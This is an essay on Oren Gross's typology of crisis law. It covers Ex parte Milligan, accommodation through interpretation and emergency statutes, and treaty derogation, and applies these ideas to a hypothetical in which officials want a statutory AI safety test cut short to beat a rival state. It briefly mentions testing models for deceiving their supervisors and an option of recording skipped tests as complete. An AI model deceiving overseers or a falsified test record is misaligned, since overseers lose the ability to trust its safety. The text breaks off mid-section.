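# Three models of crisis law (business as usual, accommodation and extra-legal measures) and skipped AI safety testing

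## The question the three models answer

Emergency powers are the powers a government uses against a war, a rebellion, a terrorist attack or another sudden danger when its ordinary powers seem too weak or too slow. They have long been awkward for constitutional democracies, where the government may do only what the law allows, because an emergency is when officials most want to do more. In July 1861, after taking several steps of doubtful legality at the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln asked Congress whether all the laws but one should go unenforced, and the government itself fall to pieces, to keep that one law from being broken.

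In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross sorted the possible answers into three models. Under the business as usual model, the same law applies in an emergency as in normal times, and the government gains no new powers. The classic American statement of this model is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which Justice Davis wrote for the US Supreme Court that the Constitution applies equally in war and in peace.

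Under accommodation, the law adapts to a crisis by lawful means. Judges reinterpret existing rules, the legislature amends them, or the government uses special emergency powers. In *Models of accommodation*, the opening chapter of their book *Law in Times of Crisis*, Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (2006) name the Roman dictatorship as the prototype because the Romans made an emergency office a regular part of their constitution.

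The extra-legal measures model is Gross's own proposal. Under it, officials may break the law in an extreme case, provided they say so openly and submit to public judgment afterwards. The public, directly or through its representatives, may then punish them or approve what they did. This approval, called ratification, can take the form of an indemnity statute (a law that shields officials from liability), a pardon or re-election.

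### Where the typology comes from and what it covers

Gross wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Bush had authorized special military tribunals for foreigners suspected of terrorism, and Congress approved a new Department of Homeland Security just before the article went to print. The leading American textbooks on constitutional law were of little help on these measures, and several had no index entry for "emergency". But Gross says the article is neither an American study nor a post-September 11 one, and much of its evidence comes from Israel, Ireland and Britain.

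Other scholars divide the field similarly. Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, describes strict, accommodation and extralegal approaches to the powers of the US president, and credits Gross, Jules Lobel (1989) and Mark Tushnet (2005) with versions of the scheme. Bradley sees drawbacks in all three approaches, so a reader can accept the division without accepting Gross's case for the third model.

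Gross built the typology for violent crises, meaning wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, and mostly left out economic crises and natural disasters. He did so because a violent crisis may demand action before the executive can consult anyone, while an economic crisis usually leaves the other branches of government enough time to take part. Later authors have applied the third model in other settings. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies it to the air strikes on Syria, where the law at issue was international.

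Applying the models to AI safety tests stretches them further, because a race between two states to build the stronger AI model is not a violent crisis in Gross's sense. But if the models are limited to violent crises because those leave little time, then whether they fit the race depends on how much time it leaves. If a legislature could meet and vote before the danger arrives, much of the case for acting outside the law disappears.

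### Why emergencies trouble a state that must obey its own law

Some of the trouble is plain haste. After an attack it is easier to pass a new law than to find out why the old ones failed, and a new law lets a government show that it is doing something. Gross collects examples:

- On March 9, 1933, with every bank in the United States shut, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act within an hour of receiving it. Members had a single copy of the bill, which someone read out to them.
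- In 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the House of Commons passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in less than 24 hours.
- In 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, having dropped much of the usual committee work and debate.
- In the same year the Commons took sixteen hours over a 118-page antiterrorism bill, although another terrorism act had come into force only nine months earlier.

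Clare Short, then a civil servant and later a British minister, attended the 1974 debate and sat next to the bill's drafter. After a few speeches she whispered to him that the bill would not stop any terrorists. By the account Gross cites, he replied that she knew very well that stopping terrorists was not the point, and that the bill was meant to appease the Conservatives and the tabloids.

Gross expects little resistance from the courts either. Judges, like other citizens, want their side to win wars, and they are sensitive to accusations of getting in the way. So they tend to defer when a government pleads national security.

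The best data on this come from *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Segal and colleagues, 2005), which analysed every civil rights and liberties case that the US Supreme Court decided over six decades. The justices were substantially more likely to curtail rights when a crisis threatened the nation's security. But the effect seemed to be confined to cases unrelated to the war, even though almost any theory of deference would lead us to expect it first in the war cases. The study covers only one court in one country, and Gross's claim covers many, but the claim about judges still looks shakier than the one about legislatures.

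Gross also argues that a frightened public accepts harsh measures more readily when it believes they are temporary and will fall on somebody else. If everyone feels safer and the measures fall on a small group, a leader who goes too far meets hardly any opposition, especially when the people in that group are foreigners who cannot vote.

Frightened people also judge risk badly. They rate an event as more likely when they can easily picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and the collapse of the Twin Towers is especially easy to picture. When an outcome is dreadful enough, they may ignore how probable it is. Gross takes this point from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it probability neglect. And they give too little weight to harms that are years away, such as a slow loss of legal protections, compared with safety now.

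Together, these pressures make states more likely to overreact than to underreact, and overreaction is the mistake that worries Gross most. Terrorists count on it, because they usually cannot defeat a state by force but can provoke it into discrediting itself. Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court said in 1987 that after each security crisis the United States had regretted its treatment of civil liberties, but had done the same in the next one.

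Chief Justice William Rehnquist was more optimistic about the record. He thought the United States had gradually become better at protecting liberties in wartime, and that the balance should shift somewhat towards order while a war lasts. Gross accepts that some such balancing is necessary, but people under the strain of war may not be able to tell how far the balance should shift.

All this assumes that the emergency is real. Tsai, in *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), warns that American presidents now find it easy and tempting to invent one, because invoking a crisis brings extraordinary power. An official who is told there is no time to follow the rules therefore needs to check whether the danger exists and whether the rules would actually hinder the response.

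### Two assumptions under the older models

Business as usual and accommodation look like opposites, but Gross finds two shared beliefs underneath them.

The assumption of separation is the belief that people can keep emergencies, and the measures taken in them, apart from normal times and normal law. Accommodation depends on it because citizens accept changes to the law in a crisis on the expectation that they will be reversed afterward. Business as usual has no emergency law to keep apart, but Gross argues that it needs the assumption too, because the model is believable only while emergencies are short and rare. If a crisis lasts for years, pressure to act builds, and crisis rules begin to enter ordinary law without being labelled as such. Gross thinks the historical record refutes the assumption, which would damage both models.

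The assumption of constitutionality is the belief that every response to a crisis must be found within the constitution. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Law for all seasons*, point out that the two older models, business as usual and accommodation, both start from this assumption and differ only on whether existing law already contains the answer. The reasoning behind it is that a democracy that fights lawless enemies by lawless means may defeat them but become much less democratic in the process.

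The extra-legal measures model drops this second assumption, though Gross takes the worry behind it seriously. Gross argues that an official who openly breaks a rule once leaves the rule as it was, while a judge or legislature that keeps stretching the rule to cover each new crisis changes it for everybody. Gross still wants to protect ordinary law, but relies on the line between legal and illegal acts because the line between emergencies and normal times has not held.

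### Political realism and concealed breach

Two other ways of behaving in a crisis resemble the third model from a distance, and neither belongs to the typology.

Political realism here means the view that law does not apply when the survival of the state is at stake. On this view, governments should do whatever works, limited only by efficiency and resources. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, illustrate it with a comment by Dean Acheson, the former US secretary of state, on the naval quarantine of Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962. Acheson denied that the propriety of the quarantine was a legal question: "The survival of states is not a matter of law."

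A realist and an official following Gross's model might take the same action but disagree about what they owe afterwards. The realist thinks there is nothing to confess because no rule applied. On Gross's model, the rule did apply and the official broke it, so the official must admit this, give reasons, and wait for a judgment that may lead to prosecution. Gross considers that uncertainty important because an official who cannot count on forgiveness has a reason to hold back unless the stakes are very high.

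Concealed breach means breaking a rule while hiding or denying it. None of the three models approves of it, but it may well be the most common response. Gross discusses the familiar hypothetical in which police hold a suspect who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and supposes that they will torture the suspect to find it. Afterward, the police might deny that it happened, call what they did something less than torture, or argue that necessity made it lawful. They might even have asked a judge for a warrant beforehand.

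The last two replies belong to accommodation because they rely on stretching the law. A flat denial is concealed breach. Calling torture by a milder name is harder to place. The police are accommodating if they sincerely read the rule that way and lay out the facts for a court to judge, but concealing if they know better and use the name as cover. An outsider often cannot tell which they are doing, and this matters for any rule whose key terms are vague.

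### Release gates and an invented case

A release gate is a test or review that an AI model must pass before a company releases it or uses it internally. Testers might check whether the model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Gates on internal use matter because a company can gain a great deal from an unreleased model by having it write software or help develop its successor.

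A gate can come from a company's own safety policy, a government request or a statute. A company can usually amend or ignore its own policy without breaking any law, though it may break a public promise. Refusing a government request also breaks no law, though a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has little choice but to comply. The three models are about departures from law, so they apply directly only to a gate imposed by statute. They are at most an analogy for a company that skips a test required only by its own policy.

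In a hypothetical case, a statute requires four weeks of tests before a company uses a new AI model internally. A company has just finished training one, and national security officials want it in use immediately because their intelligence service tells them that a rival state will be ahead in two weeks. If everyone obeys the statute, the model goes into use two weeks after the rival takes the lead.

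Most of the pressures Gross describes are present here. The deadline is short, the feared outcome is vivid, and the harm from skipping a test is uncertain and would come later. The two-week figure is an estimate, and the people who supply it may have other reasons to want the model running.

But the case differs from a terrorist attack in two ways. The rule in the way is itself a safety measure, so there is danger in both keeping it and setting it aside, whereas Gross mostly weighs security against individual rights. And if the untested model turns out to be dangerous, the harm may not be limited to an unpopular minority, so the public has less reason than usual to assume that it will fall on someone else.

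The statute may or may not allow a waiver, meaning a decision under the rule that nobody has to follow it in a given case. Legislators would probably have included one if they believed in accommodation, but probably not if they believed in business as usual.

Two options fall outside all three models. The officials could announce that a domestic testing law has no bearing on a contest between great powers, which is Acheson's position. Or they could tell the company to switch on the AI model in the second week and record the tests as complete.

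## Business as usual: ordinary law applies unchanged

### *Ex parte Milligan*

On October 5, 1864, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan at home in Indiana on the orders of General Alvin Hovey, who commanded the military district. Milligan had lived in the state for twenty years and had never served in the army or navy. A military commission, a panel of officers sitting as a court, convicted him of conspiring against the government, aiding the rebels and inciting insurrection. It sentenced him to hang on May 19, 1865.

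Indiana had stayed in the Union and its ordinary courts were open. In January 1865 a federal grand jury met in Indianapolis and adjourned without charging Milligan. Nine days before he was due to hang, he petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus, a court order requiring a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. The two judges who heard the petition could not agree, so they sent the case to the Supreme Court. According to *Ex parte Milligan*, a modern introduction to the case, President Andrew Johnson postponed the execution so that the justices could rule.

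All the justices agreed that Milligan should go free, and the Habeas Corpus Act of 1863 gave them a narrow ground that was enough to free him. The Act allowed the president to suspend the writ, but it also entitled a civilian prisoner to release if a grand jury had met and adjourned without indicting him. Justice David Davis, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Milligan*, went much further. He held that Congress could not have authorized the trial, because the Constitution guarantees civilians a jury wherever the ordinary courts are open. Chief Justice Salmon Chase and three other justices did not accept this broader holding.

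The government had argued that parts of the Bill of Rights were "peace provisions", which do not apply in war. Davis replied that the Constitution applies equally in war and in peace, and that the doctrine of suspending any of it in an emergency leads to anarchy or despotism. Gross calls this position "Ordinary/Ordinary", because ordinary rules apply both in ordinary times and in an emergency.

The government can still fight, using the powers it had before the war began. Davis wrote that if Milligan was dangerous, the army could have arrested him and confined him closely, and prosecutors could then have taken their evidence to a grand jury.

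### Absolutism and perfection

Gross separates two claims that Davis treated as one. The first, absolutism, is that rights do not shrink in an emergency and the government gains no special powers unless the constitution expressly grants them. The second, perfection, is that the constitution already contains every power that any emergency could require.

The argument for absolutism starts from the text of the Constitution. The framers knew about war and included some emergency provisions. Congress may call out the militia to suppress insurrections and repel invasions, and the government may suspend habeas corpus in a rebellion or invasion if public safety requires it. Since the framers thought about emergencies and went no further, they presumably did not want anyone else to go further.

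Under absolutism alone, a country could keep every right and lose the war. Davis accepted this in principle, writing that a country that saved itself by sacrificing all its principles of liberty would not be worth saving, but he added, "Happily, it is not so." Here he relied on perfection, the idea that the lawful powers are always enough, so nobody will ever have to choose between liberty and survival. He cited the Union's recent victory as evidence.

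This is weak evidence. The Union won, but Lincoln had gone beyond his undisputed powers. Davis himself noted that Lincoln had detained suspects without trial before Congress authorized it, and that people had questioned his authority to do so. So the victory cannot show that the undisputed powers would have been enough, and one war is a small sample from which to predict every future emergency.

Critics also think Davis contradicted himself. He said the Constitution applies equally in war and in peace, yet he accepted that the government may suspend habeas corpus, and that the army may govern a place where war has actually closed the courts, for as long as they stay closed. A defender can reply that the second exception depends on whether war has closed the courts, which anyone can check, and not on a general's opinion of the danger. In Indiana the courts were open, and Davis held that the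 threat of invasion made no difference. The reply is fair, but it does not explain why Davis called the theory of necessity false and then, six pages later, wrote of martial rule, "As necessity creates the rule, so it limits its duration."

### Arguments that do not need a perfect constitution

If ordinary law does not provide enough power for every emergency, officials will sooner or later face one they cannot handle lawfully, and they will probably break the law. The better arguments for business as usual are based on the assumption that this will happen.

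Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, supplied one of them in an essay on another subject, "May Officials Think Religiously?", which appeared in the *William & Mary Law Review*'s *Religion and the State* (1986). Schauer considered how to respond to the fact that some officials will let their religious beliefs affect their decisions whatever the norm is. One option is a strategy of resistance, which means saying "no" even to the inevitable. This will not prevent the inevitable, but it may prevent something "less inevitable but more dangerous".

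Schauer extended the point to emergencies. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Under that much pressure, judges may well give way again. But if the law permits this, they become more likely to give way in later cases where the pressure is lower. The strategy of resistance is meant for those later cases, so a ban that fails in the worst emergency can still be worth having if it holds in many lesser ones.

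Gross suggests why a flat ban might make officials more careful. They may feel moral inhibitions about breaking the law, they risk public exposure if the measure later turns out to have been unnecessary, and they face a remote chance of being prosecuted or sued. This is a guess about how officials behave, though a reasonable one. It also makes business as usual more like Gross's own extra-legal measures model than it first appears, because under both, officials will presumably break the law occasionally. The main difference is that under Gross's model an official may sometimes be right to do so.

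In *The Pathological Perspective*, Blasi (1985) made the related argument that courts should design free speech law for pathological periods, when intolerance of unorthodox ideas is most widespread and governments are most able to stifle dissent. Courts should do this in calm times, when they can think clearly. In practice this means simple rules. A judge who has to decide whether a speech creates a "clear and present danger" must first assess the state of society, and a frightened judge will tend to find the danger both clear and present. Blasi also favoured procedures that resist urgency because they are formal and rigid or have built-in delays.

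Gross treats Blasi's pathological perspective as equivalent to business as usual, but Blasi did not apply it to the whole Constitution. It suits rules whose main purpose is to preserve something. Some clauses, such as the guarantee of equal protection, may instead do the most good if judges read them with unusually idealistic periods in mind.

Defenders of this model also argue that fixed rules have symbolic value. In 1991 the law professor Laurence Tribe advised those drafting a constitution for Czechoslovakia that popular respect for a constitution may protect people from tyranny better than its provisions do. Gross argues that the more firmly established a rule is, the harder it is for a government to persuade the public that breaking it is necessary. Some defenders call the unchanging constitution a useful myth, which seems risky because the myth is useful only while people believe it.

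There is also a slippery slope, because officials are more likely to use a power they already have than one they must first obtain, and each use makes a slightly less urgent use easier to defend.

Justice Joseph Story cautioned in 1816 that it is always doubtful to argue against a power because it might be abused. That is a fair caution, since people can abuse any power, but the person who wants emergency powers is often the one who decides whether there is an emergency. Story himself held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that the president alone could judge whether an invasion was imminent (Tyler, 2023, *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency*).

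The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to similar claims by the Trump administration. It says the administration has used powers meant for invasion, war and grave national security threats to deal with essentially normal political problems in immigration and trade, and has argued in court that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics reply that governments facing a serious threat will do whatever they think necessary, so anyone who insists that the law stays the same must be naive or hypocritical. Justice Miriam Ben-Porat of the Israeli Supreme Court wrote that judges should recognize that, in some cases, the people responsible for a state's survival will regard breaking the law as unavoidable.

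Israel also provides Gross's main example. The law limited what interrogators of the General Security Service, or Shin Bet, could do to Palestinian terrorism suspects, but the interrogators used force anyway. In May 1987 the government set up a commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court. Its report, *Commission of Inquiry into the Methods of Investigation*, opens with the government's instruction to examine both the interrogations and the court testimony about them. JTA's *Report Finds Shin Bet Used Coercion to Extract Confessions* explains why the testimony mattered: interrogators had committed perjury as well as using harsh methods. They had broken the law on a large scale and concealed it. The commission thought that a legal system that knowingly ignores such conduct is open to a charge of hypocrisy.

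If people notice that practice departs from the law in every crisis, they may conclude that the law is unrealistic and take it less seriously in general. Politicians may also go further than they would have under a more flexible law. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, warned that if respect for civil liberties means paralysis, no serious politician will hesitate to sacrifice them, and the public will applaud.

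The commission concluded that the criminal law's defence of necessity allowed interrogators to use a moderate measure of physical pressure. That interpretation stood until 1999, when the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that interrogators had no general authority to use such pressure. According to JTA, the commission also proposed guidelines and stronger outside supervision, but it rejected prosecutions because the interrogators could plead justification and trials would wreak havoc in the service.

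A defender of business as usual would say that the commission chose the wrong remedy for the state's hypocrisy. The state was hypocritical because it had a rule and did not enforce it, so enforcing the rule would have ended the hypocrisy just as well as relaxing it. One legal critic objected at the time that the commission's reading both excused the force already used and permitted more of it.

Vladeck defends a broader version of this view in *Bonus 197*, an issue of a newsletter about the US Supreme Court. He argues that when officials do something bad, it is worse if lawyers and judges then rationalize it. He thinks Americans have unequivocally repudiated the legal arguments for wartime internment, but have not yet repudiated those for torture after September 11 to the same degree. If so, a false legal justification can do harm long after the conduct has stopped.

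Even so, the Israeli case is a problem for the strategy of resistance. Fear of exposure was supposed to make officials hesitate, but interrogators who were willing to lie in court apparently did not fear it enough. A flat ban needs some way to check whether people obey it, or they may learn to hide what they do.

### The charge of irrelevance

The other main objection is that the Supreme Court decided *Milligan* in April 1866, a year after the main Confederate army surrendered, and did not intervene when a similar case reached it during the war. The Court published its opinions in *Milligan* in December 1866.

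On May 1, 1863, the Ohio politician Clement Vallandigham told a large public meeting that the Civil War was "wicked, cruel, and unnecessary" and that its purpose was to crush liberty. General Ambrose Burnside had recently forbidden people in his military department to declare sympathy for the enemy. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ex parte Vallandigham*, soldiers arrested Vallandigham four days after the speech, and his trial before a military commission began the next day. He protested that he was a civilian and had a right to a jury. The commission sentenced him to prison for the rest of the war, but Lincoln had him sent across the Confederate lines instead.

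Vallandigham asked the Supreme Court to review his trial. In February 1864, in *Ex parte Vallandigham*, the Court held that it had no power to review it, because a military commission was not one of the courts whose proceedings Congress had allowed it to review.

Gross sees no substantial difference between the facts of the two cases. A careful lawyer can still reconcile the decisions, because Vallandigham asked the justices to review the commission's record directly, while Milligan filed a habeas petition in a lower court under the 1863 act. But Davis came close to conceding the critics' point when he wrote that the temper of wartime "did not allow that calmness in deliberation" which a legal question requires. If judges can say that the law is the same in war only after the war is over, that does little for the people the army locks up during it. The one judicial attempt during the Civil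 War to restrain the president, *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), also failed, because the army ignored the order to release the prisoner.

A late ruling may still help the next generation. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued, against those who would have courts wait until a war is over, that a decision for civil liberty sets a precedent for future wars and that a prisoner like Milligan would hardly agree to wait. The Milligan ruling also carried some risk for the justices. Many Republicans feared it would obstruct their plans for the defeated South, and their newspapers compared it to *Dred Scott*, the Court's notorious proslavery decision of 1857. Davis complained about this in a letter to his brother-in-law and said the opinion would have been worthless for the future if the Court had toadied to the prevailing view.

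Judges have also occasionally ruled against the government while a crisis was still under way. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills whose workers were about to strike. Tyler adds several decisions from the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, from 2021, the Court overrode a governor's limits on attendance at worship, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges must hold governments to the Constitution in a crisis, "perhaps especially" then.

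Tyler, a recent defender of business as usual, concedes that it does not describe American history. By Tyler's account, courts have deferred to the government in most emergencies, so in practice the Constitution has meant something different at those times. Even the pandemic record is mixed. The Court closely scrutinized restrictions on worship but deferred to the government on abortion and prison conditions, and Tyler suspects that many justices were following their views on the merits of each case.

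Tyler recommends the model anyway, because people may not agree that there is an emergency, and emergencies no longer have clear beginnings and ends. Like Gross, Tyler expects governments to overreact, and adds that they may not be fully open with the courts. Tyler also thinks disaster is unlikely if judges apply the usual standards. This last point resembles Davis's claim of perfection but is much easier to defend, because it is only about what is likely.

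Tyler's version is also narrower than Gross's. It requires judges to review emergency measures as strictly as any others, but a legislature could accept this and still pass special emergency laws. Under Gross's definition, there would be no such laws.

The historical record is a serious problem for Davis's view that the law actually stays the same in war. It is less of a problem for the strategy of resistance, since Schauer expected courts to give way under extreme pressure. Schauer would be wrong if flat bans restrained officials and judges no more than flexible rules do, but the Civil War cases cannot show this because they include no flexible rule for comparison.

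### The four-week test

In the hypothetical case of the AI safety statute, business as usual requires the company to complete all four weeks of tests, even if the rival state is ahead during the last two. Meanwhile, officials do what they can with their other lawful powers.

A believer in perfection would say that those two weeks cannot be fatal. A defender who has given up perfection cannot promise this, and has to rely instead on Schauer's argument that if officials skip the tests this time because of an intelligence estimate, they will find it easier to skip them next time because of a weaker one. Blasi's argument also fits if the tests are meant to preserve public safety. A fixed period of four weeks is a built-in delay that officials can apply without judging how frightening the rival is.

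The legislature may still change the statute, but under the model as Gross and Ní Aoláin describe it, legislators may not do so to accommodate a crisis. An amendment that exempts this one AI model, or all AI models during a national emergency, would therefore be accommodation. Shortening the tests to two weeks for every company, because testers now work faster, would be ordinary legislation. The case is harder if the legislature passes that same general amendment in a single night because of the rival. A strict defender of the model should oppose it, because the crisis would be the reason for the change even though the new rule would apply to everyone.

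Davis's exception for closed courts suggests what kind of testing waiver a defender of business as usual might tolerate. If a fire destroyed the only laboratory able to run the tests, outsiders could confirm that testing was impossible, and the waiver could end when the laboratory reopened. A forecast that a rival will be ahead in two weeks is more like the threatened invasion of Indiana, which Davis rejected as a reason for martial law.

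## Accommodation: law bends through special powers and exceptions

Under accommodation, a forecast of danger can be enough to justify changing what the law allows. Officials still need legal authority for whatever they do, and ordinary rules stay in place as far as possible. Gross describes this as a compromise meant to keep a state faithful to the rule of law while giving it enough power to get through the crisis.

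Accommodation has four main forms: wider readings of existing rules, amendments to ordinary statutes, emergency statutes that take effect only when somebody declares an emergency, and claims that the constitution gives a president emergency powers it does not mention. Human rights treaties add a variant called derogation, in which a state announces that it is suspending some of its obligations.

### Reading old rules more widely

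When judges accommodate a crisis by interpretation, they give the law a new reading without changing its text. Gross calls this "Ordinary/Emergency", meaning ordinary rules with an emergency reading.

Chief Justice Chase took this approach in *Milligan*. He agreed with Davis that all the government's powers come from the Constitution, but thought their reach depends on circumstances. In his view, Congress could authorize military commissions in wartime to try civilians in places where it judged that the public was in great and imminent danger. The president could not do this alone. Chase accepted that powers would expand and rights would contract in a crisis, as necessary for survival.

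Chase lost that argument in 1866, but the Supreme Court adopted much the same view half a century later. In 1916 a dispute over working hours threatened to stop the country's railroads. At President Wilson's request, Congress passed the Adamson Act, which largely gave the workers what they wanted. The companies sued, arguing that the power to regulate interstate commerce did not cover such a law, and lost five to four. Chief Justice White wrote that an emergency "may not call into life a power which has never lived", but may be a reason to use a power that the government already has. Justice Day wrote in dissent that no emergency could justify violating constitutional rights, and that the Court had already answered this argument in *Milligan*.

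The Court ruled on March 19, 1917, when the United States was about to enter the First World War. The day before, after German submarines had sunk three American ships, the railroad companies had given in to the workers' demand. Gross thinks the timing supports the suspicion that the Court would have decided *Milligan* the other way during the Civil War.

Congress passed the act under threat of a strike. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilson v. New* (1917) on Justia, the act set a permanent eight-hour standard and a temporary scale of minimum wages, which would stay in force for a reasonable time while the two sides negotiated.

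The Court went further in the Great Depression. It upheld, again by five votes to four, a Minnesota law protecting people who could not pay their mortgages, although the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. The encyclopedia entry *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* explains that a state court could postpone the final foreclosure for up to two years while the lender received a reasonable rent. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Home Building & Loan Assn. v. Blaisdell* (1934) repeats White's distinction almost exactly: an emergency does not increase power, but may "furnish occasion" for using it. It adds that judges should not apply the contract clause like a mathematical formula. FindLaw's *Home Bldg. & Loan Ass'n v. Blaisdell* says the law's legitimate public purpose, reasonable conditions and limited duration counted in its favour.

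Justice Sutherland argued in dissent that the framers had adopted the contract clause specifically to stop states from rescuing debtors in hard times. If he was right, the majority had made an exception for the situation the clause was meant to cover.

The distinction between creating a power and providing an occasion to use it seems rather thin. If a power reaches further in an emergency than in normal times, the people subject to it may not notice that it is an old one. The distinction does impose some limit, since the government has to name a power it already holds, but most governments already have many powers to choose from.

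Judges can also reverse a shift in interpretation. The legal scholar William Stuntz observed that American courts have tended to loosen the limits on police searches and questioning when crime rises, and to tighten them when it falls, usually after a long delay. This is the best evidence of such reversals in Gross's article, although it comes from ordinary crime.

### Amended laws and dormant powers

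When legislators amend ordinary law because of a crisis, they put emergency rules inside ordinary statutes, which Gross calls "Emergency/Ordinary". Stuntz noticed that antiterrorism laws often give the police powers they can use against any crime, so a later reader might never guess what prompted the statute.

A special emergency statute is easier to recognize. It may stand alone or form part of an ordinary act, but its powers are for emergencies only, and usually someone has to declare one first. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how the president declares a national emergency. The declaration makes available powers that Congress has placed in several hundred provisions of other statutes.

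One of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block foreign exchange dealings, transfers of credit and transactions in foreign-owned property.

Even a statutory definition that sounds demanding is a weak limit if the person who wants the power is the only one who applies it. When President Reagan put an embargo on Nicaragua, a company argued in court that Nicaragua was not the kind of threat the statute defines. In 1986 a federal judge held that this was a political question, which courts do not decide.

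### Powers the constitution does not mention

A president who claims inherent power argues that the office itself includes whatever emergency powers are necessary, so using them is lawful without a new statute from Congress or a new interpretation of the law by a judge. Presidents have argued this since Lincoln, who defended some of his acts of 1861 partly on this ground.

Courts sometimes refuse to allow special powers, as in the steel seizure case of 1952. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) discusses a later test, the case of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom President Bush had put in a Navy prison indefinitely as an "enemy combatant". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that being commander in chief did not entitle Bush to do this without clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2004 because Padilla had filed the case in the wrong district,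 and did not decide whether the detention was lawful.

This is the form of accommodation most open to abuse, because the person who wants the power is also the one who finds it in the constitution. It can come very close to Acheson's view that no law applies. But a president who claims a legal power at least accepts that there is a legal question, which a court can answer.

### Derogation, and rights that no emergency can suspend

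Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, lets a state suspend some of its obligations under the treaty during an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency. It may suspend obligations only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and must tell them again when the suspension ends.

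Some rights stay in force throughout:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture and cruel treatment
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from prison for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment under retroactive criminal laws
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

In *The Constitutional Contours of EU Crisis Law*, Kukavica (2026) classifies derogation as an international model of accommodation. Constitutional models typically change who decides in a crisis and how, for instance by moving decisions from the legislature to the executive. Derogation instead temporarily relieves a state of a duty.

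Opponents of such clauses worried that including them in treaties would encourage states to use them. But unlike White's formula, the list sets limits in advance, so a judge can rule that torture is unlawful without first asking how serious the emergency is.

In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus describes Britain's response to September 11. The government wanted to remove foreigners it suspected of terrorism but could not deport them, because they risked torture at home. It respected their right not to be sent back to torture, but derogated from the right to liberty and detained them without charge for as long as it considered them dangerous.

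### The case for bending

The opposite of Schauer's strategy of resistance is for the law to permit what officials will inevitably do, so that they do not have to break it. The rule keeps its authority, but Schauer saw the danger that people may take the permission to be wider than it is.

The strongest argument for accommodation is probably that it is easier to undo than openly breaking the law. An emergency statute can have an expiry date, a court can strike it down, and a later legislature can repeal it. Officials who have learned that they can ignore the law, however, may do so again. Gross draws the opposite conclusion, because a rule stretched in an emergency may stay that way afterward. Which view is right depends largely on what has happened after past emergencies.

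Gross also reports an argument that lawful emergency powers can lead to milder measures, from a 1969 law review note on West Germany's new emergency laws. A government without such powers may hesitate to act illegally until the danger has grown, and then need more drastic measures. This is plausible for a rebellion that a few early arrests could stop. It is less convincing where officials cannot tell a real danger from a false alarm, because many of their early measures will then be responses to false alarms.

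### Should judges defer?

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, make the best-known case for deferring to the executive in emergencies. They care less about legal doctrine than about how far judges should trust the executive. They assume that judges who defer a lot in emergencies and judges who defer little would permit the same things in normal times. In an emergency, they argue, speed and decisiveness become more valuable, so violations of rights that would normally be intolerable become tolerable.

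Judges will sometimes strike the wrong balance in emergencies, but they do that in peacetime too, so a critic of deference has to show that it works worse in emergencies than in peacetime. Posner and Vermeule examine two arguments that it does. They reject the first, that powers ratchet upwards with each crisis, for lack of a mechanism. The second is that frightened people choose bad policies, so courts should hold them to the normal rules.

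Posner and Vermeule reply that the argument from panic assumes people can step outside their own fear and restrain it. They accept that officials panic, but found little evidence that constitutions or other institutions can stop them. In a companion article, *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they also deny that majorities are more likely to mistreat minorities in emergencies than at other times, and argue that courts are in a worse position to help when this happens.

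The point about panic is a serious problem for anyone who expects a rule written in calm times to enforce itself. It matters less for Blasi's built-in delays, because a waiting period can work even if everyone stays frightened, as long as officials observe it. The argument for deference also depends on the executive being honest about the danger. In *Manufactured Emergencies*, Tsai proposes that judges stop deferring when they have reason to think officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it, and that they review the facts behind the claim.

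Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies*, which reconstructs the views of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes a similar check. On this account, whether an emergency exists and how long it lasts are questions of fact. Judges treat officials' claims as important information but make the final decision themselves. A court could follow this rule and still defer heavily to officials on how to respond to a real emergency.

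Posner and Vermeule's terms do not quite match Gross's. The defenders of "strict enforcement", whom they criticize, keep the same legal tests in an emergency but accept that the results may differ, because stopping an attack is a more compelling government interest than stopping a drug sale. Under Gross's definitions, that looks like accommodation by interpretation, so some of these defenders would not count as supporters of business as usual.

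### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman accepts the need for emergency powers but trusts neither judges nor the executive to end them. His model is the Roman dictatorship, in which a consul could appoint anyone but himself as dictator, and the dictator had to leave office after six months. By Ackerman's count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and none overstayed.

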